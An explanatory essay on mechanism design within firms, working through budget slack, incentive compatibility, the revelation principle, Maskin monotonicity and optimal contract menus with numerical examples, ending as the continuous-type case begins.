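# Mechanism design in organisations: how rules and contracts get people to report what they know

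## Hidden information in organisations and how to set up the problem

Mechanism design is the branch of economic theory that studies how to choose rules for people who have their own aims and know things the rule-maker does not. Most economic theory starts from an existing institution and predicts its outcomes, but Maskin (2007), in *Mechanism Design*, describes mechanism design as the "engineering" side of economics, in which the theorist first chooses an outcome and then looks for rules that would bring it about. Its best-known uses are public, such as auctions and the financing of public goods. But the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), announcing a prize for the theory, noted that many transactions never reach an open market. They happen inside firms, where a headquarters or an employer sets the rules and someone lower down usually knows the fact that the decision depends on.

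Suppose a manager wants to run a project that will cost either $100,000 or $120,000. She knows which, but headquarters does not and thinks the two equally likely. The finished project is worth $150,000 to headquarters, so it should go ahead in either case. The obvious procedure is to ask her the cost and give her that amount.

Suppose, though, that she benefits from money she does not need, because it can buy an extra assistant, a slower schedule or a cushion against bad luck. The gap between what she asks for and what she needs is usually called slack. She will now report a cost of 120 whether the true cost is 100 or 120. If it is 120, a budget of 100 would leave her 20 short, and if it is 100, she gets 20 of slack. Headquarters therefore learns nothing from her report and pays 120 for a project that costs 110 on average.

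Headquarters could instead refuse to pay more than 100. That removes the slack, but the project no longer goes ahead when its cost is high. Headquarters then nets 50 half the time, or 25 on average, whereas always paying 120 nets a certain 30. If the project is worth only 130, the limit of 100 is better, netting 15 on average compared with 10.

Headquarters can also get the manager to report truthfully. It announces that a manager who says 100 will get a budget of 110 for certain, while a manager who says 120 will have a one-in-two chance, decided by lot, of getting 120. If her project is cheap, honesty gives her 10 and lying gives her 20 half the time, so she gains nothing on average by lying. If it is expensive, honesty gets her exactly what she needs if the project is approved, while claiming 100 would leave her 10 short. Headquarters now hears true figures, but it nets only 27.5, less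 than if it paid 120 without asking. Truthful reports are useful to the principal only as a means to an end, and getting them can reduce its net gain.

### The vocabulary, on the same example

Headquarters is the principal, the party that sets the rules, and the manager is the agent. Her type is her private information, in this case the true cost. A mechanism is a rule that turns agents' reports into decisions and payments. The lottery just described is a mechanism, and so is "120 for everybody". The payment in this example is the budget, but elsewhere it may be a bonus, a price or a fee. A direct mechanism just asks each agent to state her type. A theorem called the revelation principle allows the designer to consider only truthful direct mechanisms.

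Economists predict what people will say by looking for an equilibrium, which *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) defines as a set of messages, one per participant, where each message is the best for its sender given what the others send. Under the rule "tell us the cost and we will pay it", both types report 120 in equilibrium.

Write q(r) for the chance of approval after a report r, and b(r) for the budget that comes with approval. A manager whose true cost is c and who reports r expects

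q(r) × (b(r) − c).

The mechanism is incentive compatible if, for each true cost, this number is at least as large when r = c as when r is the false figure. For the cheap project under the lottery, this requires 1 × (110 − 100) ≥ ½ × (120 − 100), which holds with equality. The participation constraint requires that every type do at least as well by accepting the mechanism as by refusing it. If refusing is worth zero, the expensive type just meets this constraint, since ½ × (120 − 120) = 0. The cheap type's payoff of 10 is her information rent, the amount she earns above her outside option because headquarters cannot see her cost.

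Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, separates two problems that tend to occur together in real budgets. Adverse selection is the problem of getting people to share what they know honestly, as when a manager knows her project's cost before anyone signs a contract. Moral hazard is the problem of getting people to take the right actions when nobody is watching. If the project costs 100 only when the manager chases suppliers all spring, and 120 when she does not, headquarters also has a moral hazard problem, which truthful forecasts alone will not solve.

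Incentive compatibility has a stronger and a weaker form, and showing the difference takes a second manager. Suppose the manager has a rival whose project also costs 100 or 120, and headquarters wants only one of the two projects. It picks the one with the lower reported cost, tosses a coin if they tie, and gives the winner a budget equal to the loser's report. If the rival reports 120, a manager whose cost is 100 wins for certain by telling the truth and keeps 20; by lying, she would win only half the time. If the rival reports 100, she makes nothing whether or not she lies. A manager whose cost is 120 can only break even or end up 20 short if she reports 100. Neither type gains by lying, whatever the rival reports, so this rule is dominant-strategy truthful.

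Under a different payment rule, a winner who said 100 gets a flat 108 and a winner who said 120 gets 120. Suppose a manager with a cheap project thinks her rival's project is equally likely to be cheap or expensive, and expects him to be honest. If she tells the truth, she wins three times in four and earns 6 on average. If she lies, she wins one time in four and keeps 20, for an average of 5. But if she learns that the rival's project is expensive, honesty earns her 8 and lying earns 10 on average. This rule is only Bayesian incentive compatible, meaning that telling the truth is best on average, given her beliefs about an honest rival. Lying becomes the better choice once she puts the chance that his project is cheap below one in three.

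### Bonuses that reward a false budget

Few companies run lotteries over project approvals, but many set a budget or target with the manager's help and then pay her based on performance against it. Jensen (2003), in *Paying People to Lie*, describes the usual schedule. Pay is flat up to a hurdle, commonly 80% of the target, where the manager receives a bonus. The bonus then grows with performance up to perhaps 120% of the target, beyond which extra performance earns nothing more.

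Every part of that schedule depends on the target, and the target depends on what the manager says she can do, so she understates it. Her superiors know this and raise the number, whether or not they have grounds to, and by the end nobody in the negotiation has a reason to give an honest estimate. The company loses more than an undeserved bonus, because other departments plan with the same figures. In one of Jensen's cases, a regional sales vice-president at a large beverage company badly underpredicted a quarter's demand so that he could easily beat the forecast. Operations believed him, and the region ran out of the company's core product for the holiday season.

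Once the target is fixed, people can still game how they meet it, which is moral hazard. In 2001 Chrysler paid its dealers a bonus on every car they sold in a month, at a rate that depended on how close they came to a monthly target. The rate was zero below about 75% of the target, $150 from there up to the target, $250 once they reached it, and $500 above 110%. A dealer with a target of 100 would earn $50,000 by selling 100 cars in each of two months, but $72,000 by selling 80 and then 120. In April, Chrysler's sales fell 18% while the industry's fell about 10%. Jensen thinks dealers who saw they would miss the target probably pushed sales into May. Chrysler's chief executive blamed dealers' difficulty in understanding the programme.

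Jensen would keep budgets for planning but stop using them to set pay. If a manager's bonus rises in a straight line with actual performance, it doesn't depend on the target, so the manager has no monetary reason to distort the forecast. His diagnosis of the kinked schedule seems right, but his remedy has gaps, some of which he concedes. He reports a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer and colleagues in which people who had just missed a goal lied about their performance 34.8% of the time even when they weren't paid for reaching it, compared with 14.8% for people told only to do their best and 48% for people paid for reaching the goal. Jensen also found no good aggregate estimate of the losses from budget gaming. His guess that productivity could rise by 50–100% where the gaming stops relies heavily on one sociologist's records from a single machine shop, published in 1952.

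A straight-line bonus still needs a starting point, and if headquarters sets that from the manager's own forecast, the manager again has a reason to understate it. By itself, the straight line also does little about the manager with the 100-or-120 project, because she gains from the budget itself and would do so even without a bonus.

### From Hayek to the 2007 prize

The problem entered economics through an argument about whole economies. In the 1930s Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner held that central planners could match or beat the market, and Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises denied it. Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the information a planner most needs is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which machine is standing idle or which stock could cover an interruption. This knowledge is scattered among the people on the spot,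 and it is lost when summarised in statistics for a central board. Prices get round this problem. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, and hardly any of them need to know why it rose.

Hayek wrote a lot about how knowledge travels but rather little about whether the people who hold it would report it truthfully. Leonid Hurwicz addressed this second question. According to Maskin, Hurwicz found the planning debate frustrating because neither side defined its terms. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a system of messages plus a rule that assigns an outcome to them. In 1972 he added incentive compatibility, which Ledyard's *Incentive Compatibility* (1989) explains as participants not finding it advantageous to violate the rules of the process. *Mechanism Design Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2007) summarises Hurwicz's theorem that, in a standard exchange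 economy, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy, leave every participant at least as well off as staying out, and still exhaust the gains from trade.

Others soon applied the question to organisations. In 1973 Groves assumed that employees' aims differ from the organisation's and that leaders know too little to monitor them. The earlier theory of teams had assumed a common goal, so it had no incentive problem to solve. Later in the decade several economists independently arrived at general versions of the revelation principle, which made it possible to compute the loss that private information makes unavoidable. Myerson gives a small example that could equally describe two divisions of one firm. An object is worth 0 or 80 to its seller and 100 or 20 to a buyer, with all four combinations equally likely. A mediator proposes a price halfway between the stated values whenever they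 allow a deal. A seller whose true value is 0 expects to gain 30 by being honest and 45 by claiming 80. Among plans that treat the two sides alike and keep both honest, even the best lets a worthwhile deal fall through one time in twelve. In October 2007 Hurwicz, Maskin and Myerson shared the Nobel prize in economics for laying the foundations of mechanism design theory.

### What the designer has to settle first

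No instrument suits every case, and the answers to six questions do most of the work of narrowing the choice.

1. What is the objective? A headquarters that counts slack as money lost will compare the 120 budget with the 100 cap. One that only wants the project built, and regards slack as a transfer within the firm, can pay 120 and stop there.

2. Who knows what? This includes the principal's own beliefs: with the project worth 150, the cap at 100 becomes the better policy once the chance of a low cost passes 60%. It also matters whether anyone else knows the agent's secret. In an example of Maskin's, an authority must choose an energy source for two consumers who both know which of two states the world is in. Oil is right in the first state and gas in the second. If the authority asks them and tosses a coin when they disagree, one consumer always names the first state and the other always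 the second, because each has a fixed favourite between the two fuels. If disagreement leads instead to coal or nuclear power, depending on who said what, honest answers become an equilibrium. The question put to them is the same, and only the consequence of disagreeing has changed.

3. What can the principal observe and enforce? If auditors can establish the true cost afterwards, headquarters can simply reimburse it, though the manager then has little reason to keep it down. Enforcement is easy to take for granted. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, objects to the common claim that equilibria enforce themselves, since the claim covers only the moves that the rules allow. A manager whose legal moves are "100" and "120" may also be able to charge another project's bills to this one.

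4. May pay depend on reports? The lottery worked because headquarters could attach a different budget to each answer. Where law, custom or a fixed salary scale rules that out, the principal has only the decision itself to bargain with.

5. Can agents refuse? An outside supplier can walk away from a bad contract; a division manager often cannot, short of resigning. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences offers a historical case. French villages required unanimity for enclosing fields and draining marshes, English villages did not, and the English acted much earlier. That may be part of why productivity grew faster in English agriculture between 1600 and 1800.

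6. Can the principal commit? Look again at the lottery. Once the manager has said 120, headquarters knows that the project costs 120 and is worth 150, and turning it down throws away 30. If she expects headquarters to relent, she will say 120 whatever the truth is. Bonus plans have the same weakness. Managers who expect the firm to tighten the formula after a good year, Jensen warns, work out roughly where the tightening would start and hold their performance below it.

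## Reducing any set of rules to truthful reporting: the revelation principle

Once headquarters has settled those six questions, it can still choose from endless procedures. It can ask the manager for one figure, negotiate with her over three rounds, cut every request by a tenth, or make departments bid against each other. It could never compare them all, because someone can always invent another. The revelation principle makes the comparison unnecessary. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and which produces the same decisions and payments for every combination of types.

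The budget example is the simplest case. If headquarters funds every request up to 120, both types of manager ask for 120. In the truthful equivalent, headquarters asks the manager for the real cost and pays 120 whatever she answers. Because headquarters has promised not to use the answer against her, she gains nothing by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium. Headquarters may still use the figure in ways that don't affect her, such as pricing the finished product.

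### The proof

The method also works when managers with different costs tell different lies. Suppose headquarters approves a request for x, between 100 and 140, with probability (140 − x)/40, so it always approves 100 and never approves 140. A manager whose cost is 100 does best by asking for 120, which gives her a one-in-two chance of keeping 20 in slack. A manager whose cost is 120 does best by asking for 130, which gives her a one-in-four chance of keeping 10.

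Now put a mediator, perhaps a clerk or a computer program, between the manager and the old rule.

1. The manager tells the mediator her cost in confidence.
2. The mediator works out what a manager with that cost would have requested: 120 if the cost is 100, and 130 if it is 120.
3. The mediator submits that request, and headquarters applies the old rule to it.

A manager who reports a cost of 100 therefore has a one-in-two chance of getting 120, and one who reports 120 has a one-in-four chance of getting 130. If her true cost is 100, she expects to gain 10 from honesty and 7.5 from lying. If it is 120, she expects to gain 2.5 from honesty and nothing from lying. Lying wouldn't help with other numbers either, because it only makes the mediator submit the request that suits a manager with a different cost, and she was always free to submit that request herself.

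The general proof, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences sets it out, has the same steps. Let m(t) be the message that type t sends in the old equilibrium. In the new mechanism, a report of t′ produces the outcome that m(t′) produced in the old one. Type t did at least as well by sending m(t) as by sending any other message, including m(t′), so she now does at least as well by reporting t as by reporting t′. If the old procedure had several rounds, m(t) is her whole plan for what to say in each round.

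With several agents, truth-telling in the direct mechanism is the same kind of equilibrium as the one it copies. If each manager's message in the original mechanism was best whatever her colleagues sent, telling the mediator the truth is best whatever they report, so honesty is a dominant strategy. Allan Gibbard proved this version of the principle in 1973, in work on voting. He and Mark Satterthwaite also showed that when a group must choose among three or more options, and its members may rank them in any order, only a dictatorship makes honesty a dominant strategy. Because of the revelation principle, this result covers every procedure that relies on dominant strategies, including those with points, vetoes or repeated ballots.

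The version that Myerson and others published a few years later is Bayesian. Suppose two managers compete for one project, and each one's cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 100 and 120. Headquarters gives the project to the lower bidder and pays her bid. In equilibrium each manager bids halfway between her cost and 120, so a manager with a cost of 100 bids 110. In the direct version each manager reports her cost and a program places the halfway bid for her. If her rival is honest, honesty earns her the most on average. But, as with the flat payment of 108, a low-cost manager who learned that her rival's cost was high would do better to lie.

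### Honest and obedient

In 1982 Myerson extended the principle to agents who also take actions that the principal cannot see. The mediator collects everyone's type in confidence, computes the false reports they would have sent under the old rules, and works out how the old mechanism would have responded. It then computes what each person would have done next, including any disobedience, and privately recommends that action. Because "nobody can gain by lying to himself", as Myerson puts it, each agent finds it best to be honest and obedient.

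The designer must check honesty and obedience together. Suppose the manager works in either an easy market or a hard one. In an easy market, the project costs 100 whatever she does. In a hard market, it costs 105 if she chases suppliers and 130 if she does not. She would pay 15 to avoid chasing them. Headquarters plans to give her 120 and tell her to chase suppliers if she reports a hard market, and to give her 110 and no instructions if she reports an easy one.

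In an easy market, honesty earns her 10. Claiming the market is hard and then chasing suppliers as instructed would earn her only 120 − 100 − 15 = 5, but claiming it is hard and then leaving the suppliers alone would earn her 20. To prevent that, headquarters must raise the easy-market budget to 120 as well.

Gan, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agency*, write the full requirement for one agent as a single inequality. Let π(x, a | t) be the probability that, after a report of t, the principal does x and recommends action a, and let V(x, a, t) be the agent's payoff. For every true type t and every false report t′,

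Σ π(x, a | t) V(x, a, t) ≥ Σ π(x, a | t′) max over a′ of V(x, a′, t),

where the sums run over all x and a. The left side is her payoff from honesty and obedience. The "max" on the right gives a liar the best action she could take after lying, whatever the mediator recommended.

With more than one agent, keeping recommendations private also matters. Myerson, in *Bayesian equilibrium and incentive-compatibility*, adapts an example from Robert Aumann that fits two managers in a dispute, each of whom can press or yield. If both yield, they get 4 each, and if both press, they get nothing. If only one presses, that manager gets 5 and the other gets 1. Without communication, in the equilibrium that treats them alike, each presses half the time and gets 2.5 on average. A public coin toss to decide who presses raises this average to 3.

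A mediator can do better still. It picks with equal probability among "both yield", "only the first presses" and "only the second presses", and tells each manager only his own part. A manager told to yield thinks his colleague is equally likely to press or yield, so he expects 2.5 whether he obeys or not, and may as well obey. Each manager averages 3.33. If he could see that his colleague had also been told to yield, he would press, and the plan would fail.

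### What a designer gains

In place of an endless list of procedures, the designer has a list of inequalities. For the manager with the 100-or-120 project, where q is again the chance of approval and b the budget, the inequality that matters for honesty is

q(100) × (b(100) − 100) ≥ q(120) × (b(120) − 100),

since it is the cheap type who wants to lie. The expensive type will take part only if b(120) is at least 120. Headquarters has no reason to pay more than it must, so it sets b(120) at 120 and leaves the cheap type exactly what she could get by lying, which is 20 × q(120). It should always approve a cheap project. If the finished project is worth V, headquarters then nets on average

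½ (V − 100) + ½ q(120) × (V − 140).

With V at 150 this is 25 + 5 × q(120), so headquarters does best to approve every expensive project. Paying 120 to everybody therefore beats the cap, the lottery and every other procedure in which the manager can refuse and headquarters cannot check her cost. If V is below 140, the last term is negative and headquarters should refuse the expensive project.

Economists have used the same reasoning to prove that some goals cannot be achieved. Suppose one division can sell a part to another. The part is worth w to the seller and v to the buyer. Each division knows only its own value, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In a double auction both name a price, and if the buyer's is higher they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium the seller asks 2w/3 + 1/4 over most of the range and the buyer offers 2v/3 + 1/12. They therefore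 trade only when the part is worth at least 0.25 more to the buyer, and miss trades that would bring smaller gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that no procedure with voluntary participation captures more of the gains on average. They could prove this because they only had to examine truthful direct mechanisms.

The calculations are often manageable. If an agent has ten possible types, the designer must satisfy 90 inequalities, one for each pair of a true type and a false report. When the types, actions and decisions are all finite in number, Myerson's 1982 problem is a linear programme, which computers solve routinely. But simpler contracts can be harder to find. Gan and colleagues show that some versions of the problem become intractable, even to approximate closely, when the principal is restricted to simpler offers, such as a single contract for all types.

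The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes direct mechanisms as a device for calculation. In its account, the researcher finds the best direct mechanism and then translates it into something more realistic. The revelation principle is not advice to run direct mechanisms in practice. In the budget example, the realistic version is to announce a budget of 120 and ask nothing. A direct mechanism also may not be simple, because a real manager's type is everything she knows that bears on the decision, down to Hayek's idle machine, and no form has room for all of that. The proof also does not show that people will notice that honesty is in their interest, and experiments have found many who do not.

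### The assumptions behind the proof

The proof replaces the manager's lie with a rule that gives her the same outcome when she tells the truth, so it requires a principal that will keep applying the rule after learning the truth. In the truthful version of the 120 budget, the manager reports that the cost is 100 and headquarters must still give her 120. If she expects it to pay only 100, or to cut next year's budget, she will go back to reporting 120. Without commitment, the truthful version of a rule may fail even though the original, in which she hid her cost, worked as expected.

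The agents must also be able to communicate freely and in confidence. Suppose the cost could be 100, 110 or 120 but the budget form has only two boxes, "normal" and "high". Headquarters then cannot run the direct mechanism and must decide which costs to lump together. *Limited Communication and Incentive-Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1987) studies problems of this kind. Confidentiality matters because an agent who learns another's report may gain by lying. In Myerson's example of the mediated sale, the best even-handed plan sets a price of 50 when the object is worth 0 to the seller and 100 to the buyer. That seller reports honestly as long as he does not know what the buyer said. If he first heard that the buyer had said 100, he would claim that the object was worth 80 to him. He would then sell at 80 with probability 5/6, for an expected gain of about 67, compared with 50 from reporting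 honestly.

The proof of the revelation principle assumes that any type can claim to be any other. In practice, some lies are impossible because people often have to back up a claim with documents that only some of them can produce. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, worked out when the principle still holds in such cases.

Their counterexample, which Strausz (2017) retells with three abstract types in *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information*, also works with three managers. A novice can pass for competent but not for an expert. A competent manager can pass for an expert, and an expert can only present herself as an expert. All three want a large budget. Headquarters wants to give large budgets to the competent manager and the expert, and a small one to the novice.

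Headquarters can give the large budget to a competent manager but not to a novice by reserving it for those who claim to be experts. The competent manager exaggerates and gets it, while the novice cannot exaggerate that far. No truthful direct mechanism produces the same result. If headquarters gave the large budget to everyone who claimed to be competent, the competent manager could be honest, but the novice would make the same claim and get the budget too.

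Green and Laffont's condition for avoiding this is that if one type can pass for a second, and the second for a third, the first must also be able to pass for the third. Singh and Wittman (2001) argue that this condition may be too restrictive in practice. They also show that partly checkable claims can help the designer by allowing some efficient trades that would otherwise fail.

Strausz restores the principle by redefining what a mechanism decides. The manager first makes a claim that anyone could make, and the rule then specifies both her budget and the documents she must show. A manager who says she is "competent" must produce an expert's documents to get the large budget. The competent manager can now report her type honestly, and the novice gains nothing by copying her. This solution seems convincing when headquarters can insist on seeing a particular document. When the agent chooses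 what to disclose, the designer needs a penalty severe enough to deter every type from presenting the wrong evidence.

### Two bosses

The proof also assumes that one principal sets all the rules an agent faces. Suppose an engineer with 30 spare hours a month works for both a product head and a safety head. If the safety head has taken 20 hours, the engineer can offer the product head 10. If the safety head has taken none, the engineer can offer 30. Her type is the same in both cases, so a product head who asks only about her type cannot tell which case applies. According to Pavan and Calzolari (2010), the principle fails in such settings because what the agent wants from one principal depends on what another has offered.

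The product head could also ask the engineer about the safety head's rules. But those rules may depend on what she tells the safety head about the product head's rules, which may in turn depend on the safety head's, and so on. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proved in 1999 that a language rich enough to describe all this exists, but it is too complex for most applications. More practically, each boss can offer a menu, such as 10 hours for one fee or 30 for a larger one, and let her choose. Any equilibrium with more complicated mechanisms has a counterpart in menus, but this result does not narrow down which menus to consider. Pavan and Calzolari therefore have the agent report her type and the contracts she has chosen elsewhere. This covers most cases of practical interest, though it misses some equilibria in which an indifferent agent chooses at random or reacts to offers she turned down.

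The trouble comes from principals sharing an agent. *Interacting mechanisms* (Forges, Koessler and Salamanca, 2024) studies rival corporations in which each principal deals only with its own agents, who do not see the other principal's rules. The ordinary revelation principle still applies to each corporation if the other's behaviour is held fixed. The principle can fail if the analysis also requires agents to respond sensibly to events that should never happen in equilibrium, but the paper gives conditions that restore it.

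When several principals share several agents, even the rich language of Epstein and Peters is incomplete. Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2025) show in *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* that a principal can gain by telling different agents different things about its rules, as auctioneers sometimes do by revealing a reserve price to only some bidders. They prove a new revelation principle for this setting, in which each agent reports her type and the private signals she has received from the other principals.

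Agents who report on a rival principal's offers can also agree on a false report. In *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents*, Han and Leal (2024) ran a laboratory experiment with two principals and two agents. Each principal asked both agents whether the other principal had departed from its announced offer, and paid them nothing if their answers disagreed. Both agents told the truth in 67.3% of the pairs of reports, but the estimated chance that both would lie in the same way rose from about 9% at the start to just under 20% by the end. Trying to lie together was risky, and agents in groups that managed it at least once earned about 8% less than agents in groups that never did. Lying together was also an equilibrium when both agents gained from it, so the revelation principle gave no reason to expect them to choose the truthful equilibrium.

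### Unwanted equilibria and Maskin's condition

The same thing can happen under a single principal. Suppose two site managers each have a project, and both know whether the projects cost 100 each or 120 each. Headquarters asks them separately. If both say 100, each gets 101, and if both say 120, each gets 120. If they disagree, headquarters funds neither. When the cost is 100, honest reporting is an equilibrium, since a manager whose colleague says 100 makes a profit of 1 by also saying 100 and nothing by saying 120. But both saying 120 is also an equilibrium, and it gives each of them a profit of 20.

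Headquarters can stop the managers from agreeing on a lie by changing what happens when their reports differ. The manager who said 100 now gets both projects, at 115 each, and the other gets none. If the cost is 100 and her colleague says 120, she makes 30 by telling the truth and only 20 by joining in the lie. If the cost is 120, she would lose 10 by undercutting him. Honesty is now a dominant strategy. In a survey of research on incentives inside firms, Glover traces this approach of making the desired behaviour dominant to Demski and Sappington (1984). The approach works only if headquarters can offer something, here two projects at 115, that a manager prefers to one project at 120 only when the agreed report is false.

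The implementation problem is to find a mechanism in which every equilibrium, not just one, gives the outcome the designer wants. Maskin solved it in 1977 for agents who know one another's preferences. His key condition, now known as Maskin monotonicity, applies to the rule that links people's preferences to the desired choice. If the rule picks option A and preferences then change, it must still pick A unless another option has moved above A in someone's ranking.

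To see why this is necessary, suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium that yields outcome *a* under the old preferences. Nobody can get an outcome they prefer by changing only their own message. That is still true under the new preferences, so the same messages are still an equilibrium and still yield *a*. If the rule now selects something else, this equilibrium gives the wrong outcome.

Plurality voting fails this test, as an example from the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences shows. Suppose a committee of seven is choosing among suppliers a, b and c.

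| Members | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 4, 5 | b, a, c | b, a, c |
| 6, 7 | c, b, a | b, a, c |

Before the change, a wins with three first places. Afterwards, a has not fallen behind any option in anyone's ranking and has risen past c for two members, yet b wins with four first places. So no mechanism can guarantee the plurality winner in every equilibrium. More generally, when there are at least three options and members may rank them in any order, a rule that always picks a single winner, and under which any option can win, is monotonic only if it makes one member a dictator. A designer can avoid this problem by accepting more than one outcome as good enough, or by working where preferences are more predictable, as with the site managers, who care only about money.

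Maskin also showed that monotonicity is enough if there are at least three agents and none of them has a veto, meaning that an option everyone else ranks first is always acceptable. In the usual construction, each person announces everybody's preferences. If all the announcements agree, the rule's choice goes ahead. If one person dissents, he can get only an option that, according to the preferences the others announced for him, he likes no better than that choice, so he gains only if the others are lying. The dissenter can be identified when there are three people but not when there are two, though two can be enough in particular cases, such as Maskin's example of the two energy consumers. If the disagreement is wider, whoever names the highest whole number chooses the outcome. No organisation would adopt that last step, which is there only to prevent an equilibrium of general disagreement.

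Later work extended these results to agents who do not know one another's types. The double auction between the two divisions has infinitely many equilibria besides the one described earlier, and in the worst of them the divisions realise none of the gains from trade. In 1991 Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava showed how to modify the auction so that every equilibrium is as efficient as the incentive constraints allow.

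## Writing a menu of contracts for one better-informed agent

The manager in the 100-or-120 example had one project to deliver, so headquarters could only decide whether to fund it. Usually a principal also decides how much to order, which gives it another way to tell types apart. Laffont and Martimort (2001) build most of their textbook, *The Theory of Incentives I*, on the case where the size of the order can vary.

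Suppose a division makes a component for headquarters. An order of q units is worth 10q − q²/2 thousand dollars to headquarters, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The division's unit cost is either 2 or 4 thousand dollars. The division knows its cost, but headquarters thinks the two are equally likely. The division keeps whatever is left of headquarters' payment after its costs, and it can refuse the order.

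If headquarters knew the cost, it would order until the value of one more unit, 10 − q, equalled the unit cost. It would buy 8 units for 16 from a low-cost division and 6 units for 24 from a high-cost one, netting 32 in the first case and 18 in the second, or 25 on average. But if headquarters offers these two contracts without knowing the cost, a low-cost division will take the second one, because it can make the 6 units for 12 and keep the other 12. Both types then claim a cost of 4, and headquarters nets 18.

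### The procedure

The division has two possible types, low-cost and high-cost, so by the revelation principle headquarters needs at most two contracts. The contract (q_L, t_L) is for the low-cost type and (q_H, t_H) is for the high-cost type, where t is the payment. The division reveals its type by choosing from this menu of contracts.

**Write the constraints.** Each type must prefer its own contract to the other type's, and to refusing:

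- low cost, honesty: t_L − 2q_L ≥ t_H − 2q_H
- high cost, honesty: t_H − 4q_H ≥ t_L − 4q_L
- low cost, participation: t_L − 2q_L ≥ 0
- high cost, participation: t_H − 4q_H ≥ 0

**Finding which constraints bind.** A constraint binds if it holds with equality at the best menu, so that it limits what headquarters can do. Laffont and Martimort recommend guessing which constraints bind and checking the others at the end. As with the 100-or-120 project, the first and last should bind, because the low-cost type is the one tempted to lie and the high-cost type gets no more than its cost. The third then holds automatically, because a low-cost division can always take the high-cost type's contract and fill it more cheaply.

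**Substitute.** The two binding constraints fix the payments: t_H = 4q_H and t_L = 2q_L + 2q_H. Headquarters' average profit now depends only on the quantities:

½ (10q_L − q_L²/2 − 2q_L − 2q_H) + ½ (10q_H − q_H²/2 − 4q_H).

Setting the derivative with respect to q_L to zero gives 10 − q_L = 2, so q_L = 8. Doing the same for q_H gives 10 − q_H = 4 + 2, so q_H = 4. The best menu therefore offers a choice between 8 units for 24 and 4 units for 16.

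The division's profit from each choice shows whether all four constraints hold.

| True unit cost | 8 units for 24 | 4 units for 16 | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | −8 | 0 | 0 |

Neither type can gain by choosing the other's contract. The low-cost division earns an information rent of 8 and is indifferent between the two contracts, but paying a few dollars more for the larger order would make it prefer that one.

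Headquarters nets 24 from a low-cost division and 16 from a high-cost one, an average of 20. The alternatives compare as follows.

| Policy | Order if cost is 2 | Order if cost is 4 | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters knows the cost | 8 for 16 | 6 for 24 | 25 |
| Best menu | 8 for 24 | 4 for 16 | 20 |
| Efficient quantities, with payments that keep both types honest | 8 for 28 | 6 for 24 | 19 |
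| Pay whatever cost the division claims | 6 for 24 | 6 for 24 | 18 |
| Buy only from a low-cost division | 8 for 16 | none | 16 |

### Why the high-cost division gets a smaller order

A low-cost division that poses as a high-cost one saves 2 on every unit in the high-cost contract. Its rent is therefore 2 × q_H, the cost gap multiplied by the output that headquarters orders from a high-cost division. Headquarters can reduce this rent only by ordering less from a high-cost division.

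Reducing the high-cost order from 6 units to 5 loses 0.5 of surplus if the cost is high and saves 2 of rent if it is low. Going from 5 to 4 loses 1.5 and again saves 2. A further cut to 3 would lose 2.5 to save 2, so headquarters stops at 4. It leaves the low-cost order at the efficient 8 because a high-cost division does not want that contract, so reducing the order would save no rent.

Headquarters is worse off by 5 on average than it would be with full information. The division receives 4 of this as rent, and the other 1 is surplus lost because the high-cost division makes too little. Laffont and Martimort connect this lost surplus to what the economist Harvey Leibenstein called X-inefficiency, the tendency of large firms to fall short of what their resources allow. In their reading, it need not mean bad management. An outside authority that wanted to correct it would know no more about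 the division's cost than headquarters does.

Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, quotes the French engineer Jules Dupuit on a nineteenth-century precedent. Railway companies left third-class carriages without roofs, although roofs were cheap. Dupuit wrote that they hurt the poor in order "to frighten the rich", so that passengers who could afford second class would not travel third.

If the chance of a low cost is ν rather than one half, headquarters should order from the high-cost division until

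10 − q_H = 4 + 2 × ν/(1 − ν).

As ν rises, headquarters is more likely to pay the rent and less likely to use the high-cost contract, so the order in that contract shrinks. It is 3 units when ν is 60% and zero when ν reaches 75%. With a fixed cost, the order drops to zero at a lower ν. If either type must spend 10 to start production, and the two are equally likely, the menu nets 10 on average, while buying from the low-cost type alone nets 11. Headquarters then does best to turn away a high-cost division, even though that division could have produced a surplus of 8.

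The size of the cut also depends on how much headquarters values the rent the division keeps. If it values each dollar of rent at 50 cents, the best high-cost order is 5 units. If it values each dollar in full, the best order is 6 units, the efficient quantity.

The division earns rent because it knows its cost before it signs. Suppose instead that it must sign before learning its cost, and that headquarters lets it choose afterwards between supplying 8 units for 22 and 6 units for 18. A low-cost division makes 6 from either option, and a high-cost one loses 6 on the smaller order and 10 on the larger, so each chooses its efficient quantity. The division breaks even on average and headquarters nets the full 25. Laffont and Martimort point out that this requires an agent who doesn't mind risk and can bear the loss when its cost is high. If the division can walk away on learning that its cost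 is 4, the original problem returns.

Headquarters must also commit to the menu, as with the lottery over project approvals. Once a division has chosen 4 units for 16, headquarters is tempted to order two more, which would be worth 10 and cost only 8. A low-cost division that expects headquarters to order them for 8 can earn 12 by posing as high-cost. The temptation is stronger when headquarters writes a new menu every year, knowing last year's choice.

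### A continuum of types

Costs rarely take just two values. Suppose the unit cost θ can lie anywhere between 2 and 4. Let F(θ) be the probability that the cost is θ or less, and f(θ) the corresponding density. Headquarters must now set an output q(θ) and a payment t(θ) for every possible cost, and each type could imitate infinitely many others.

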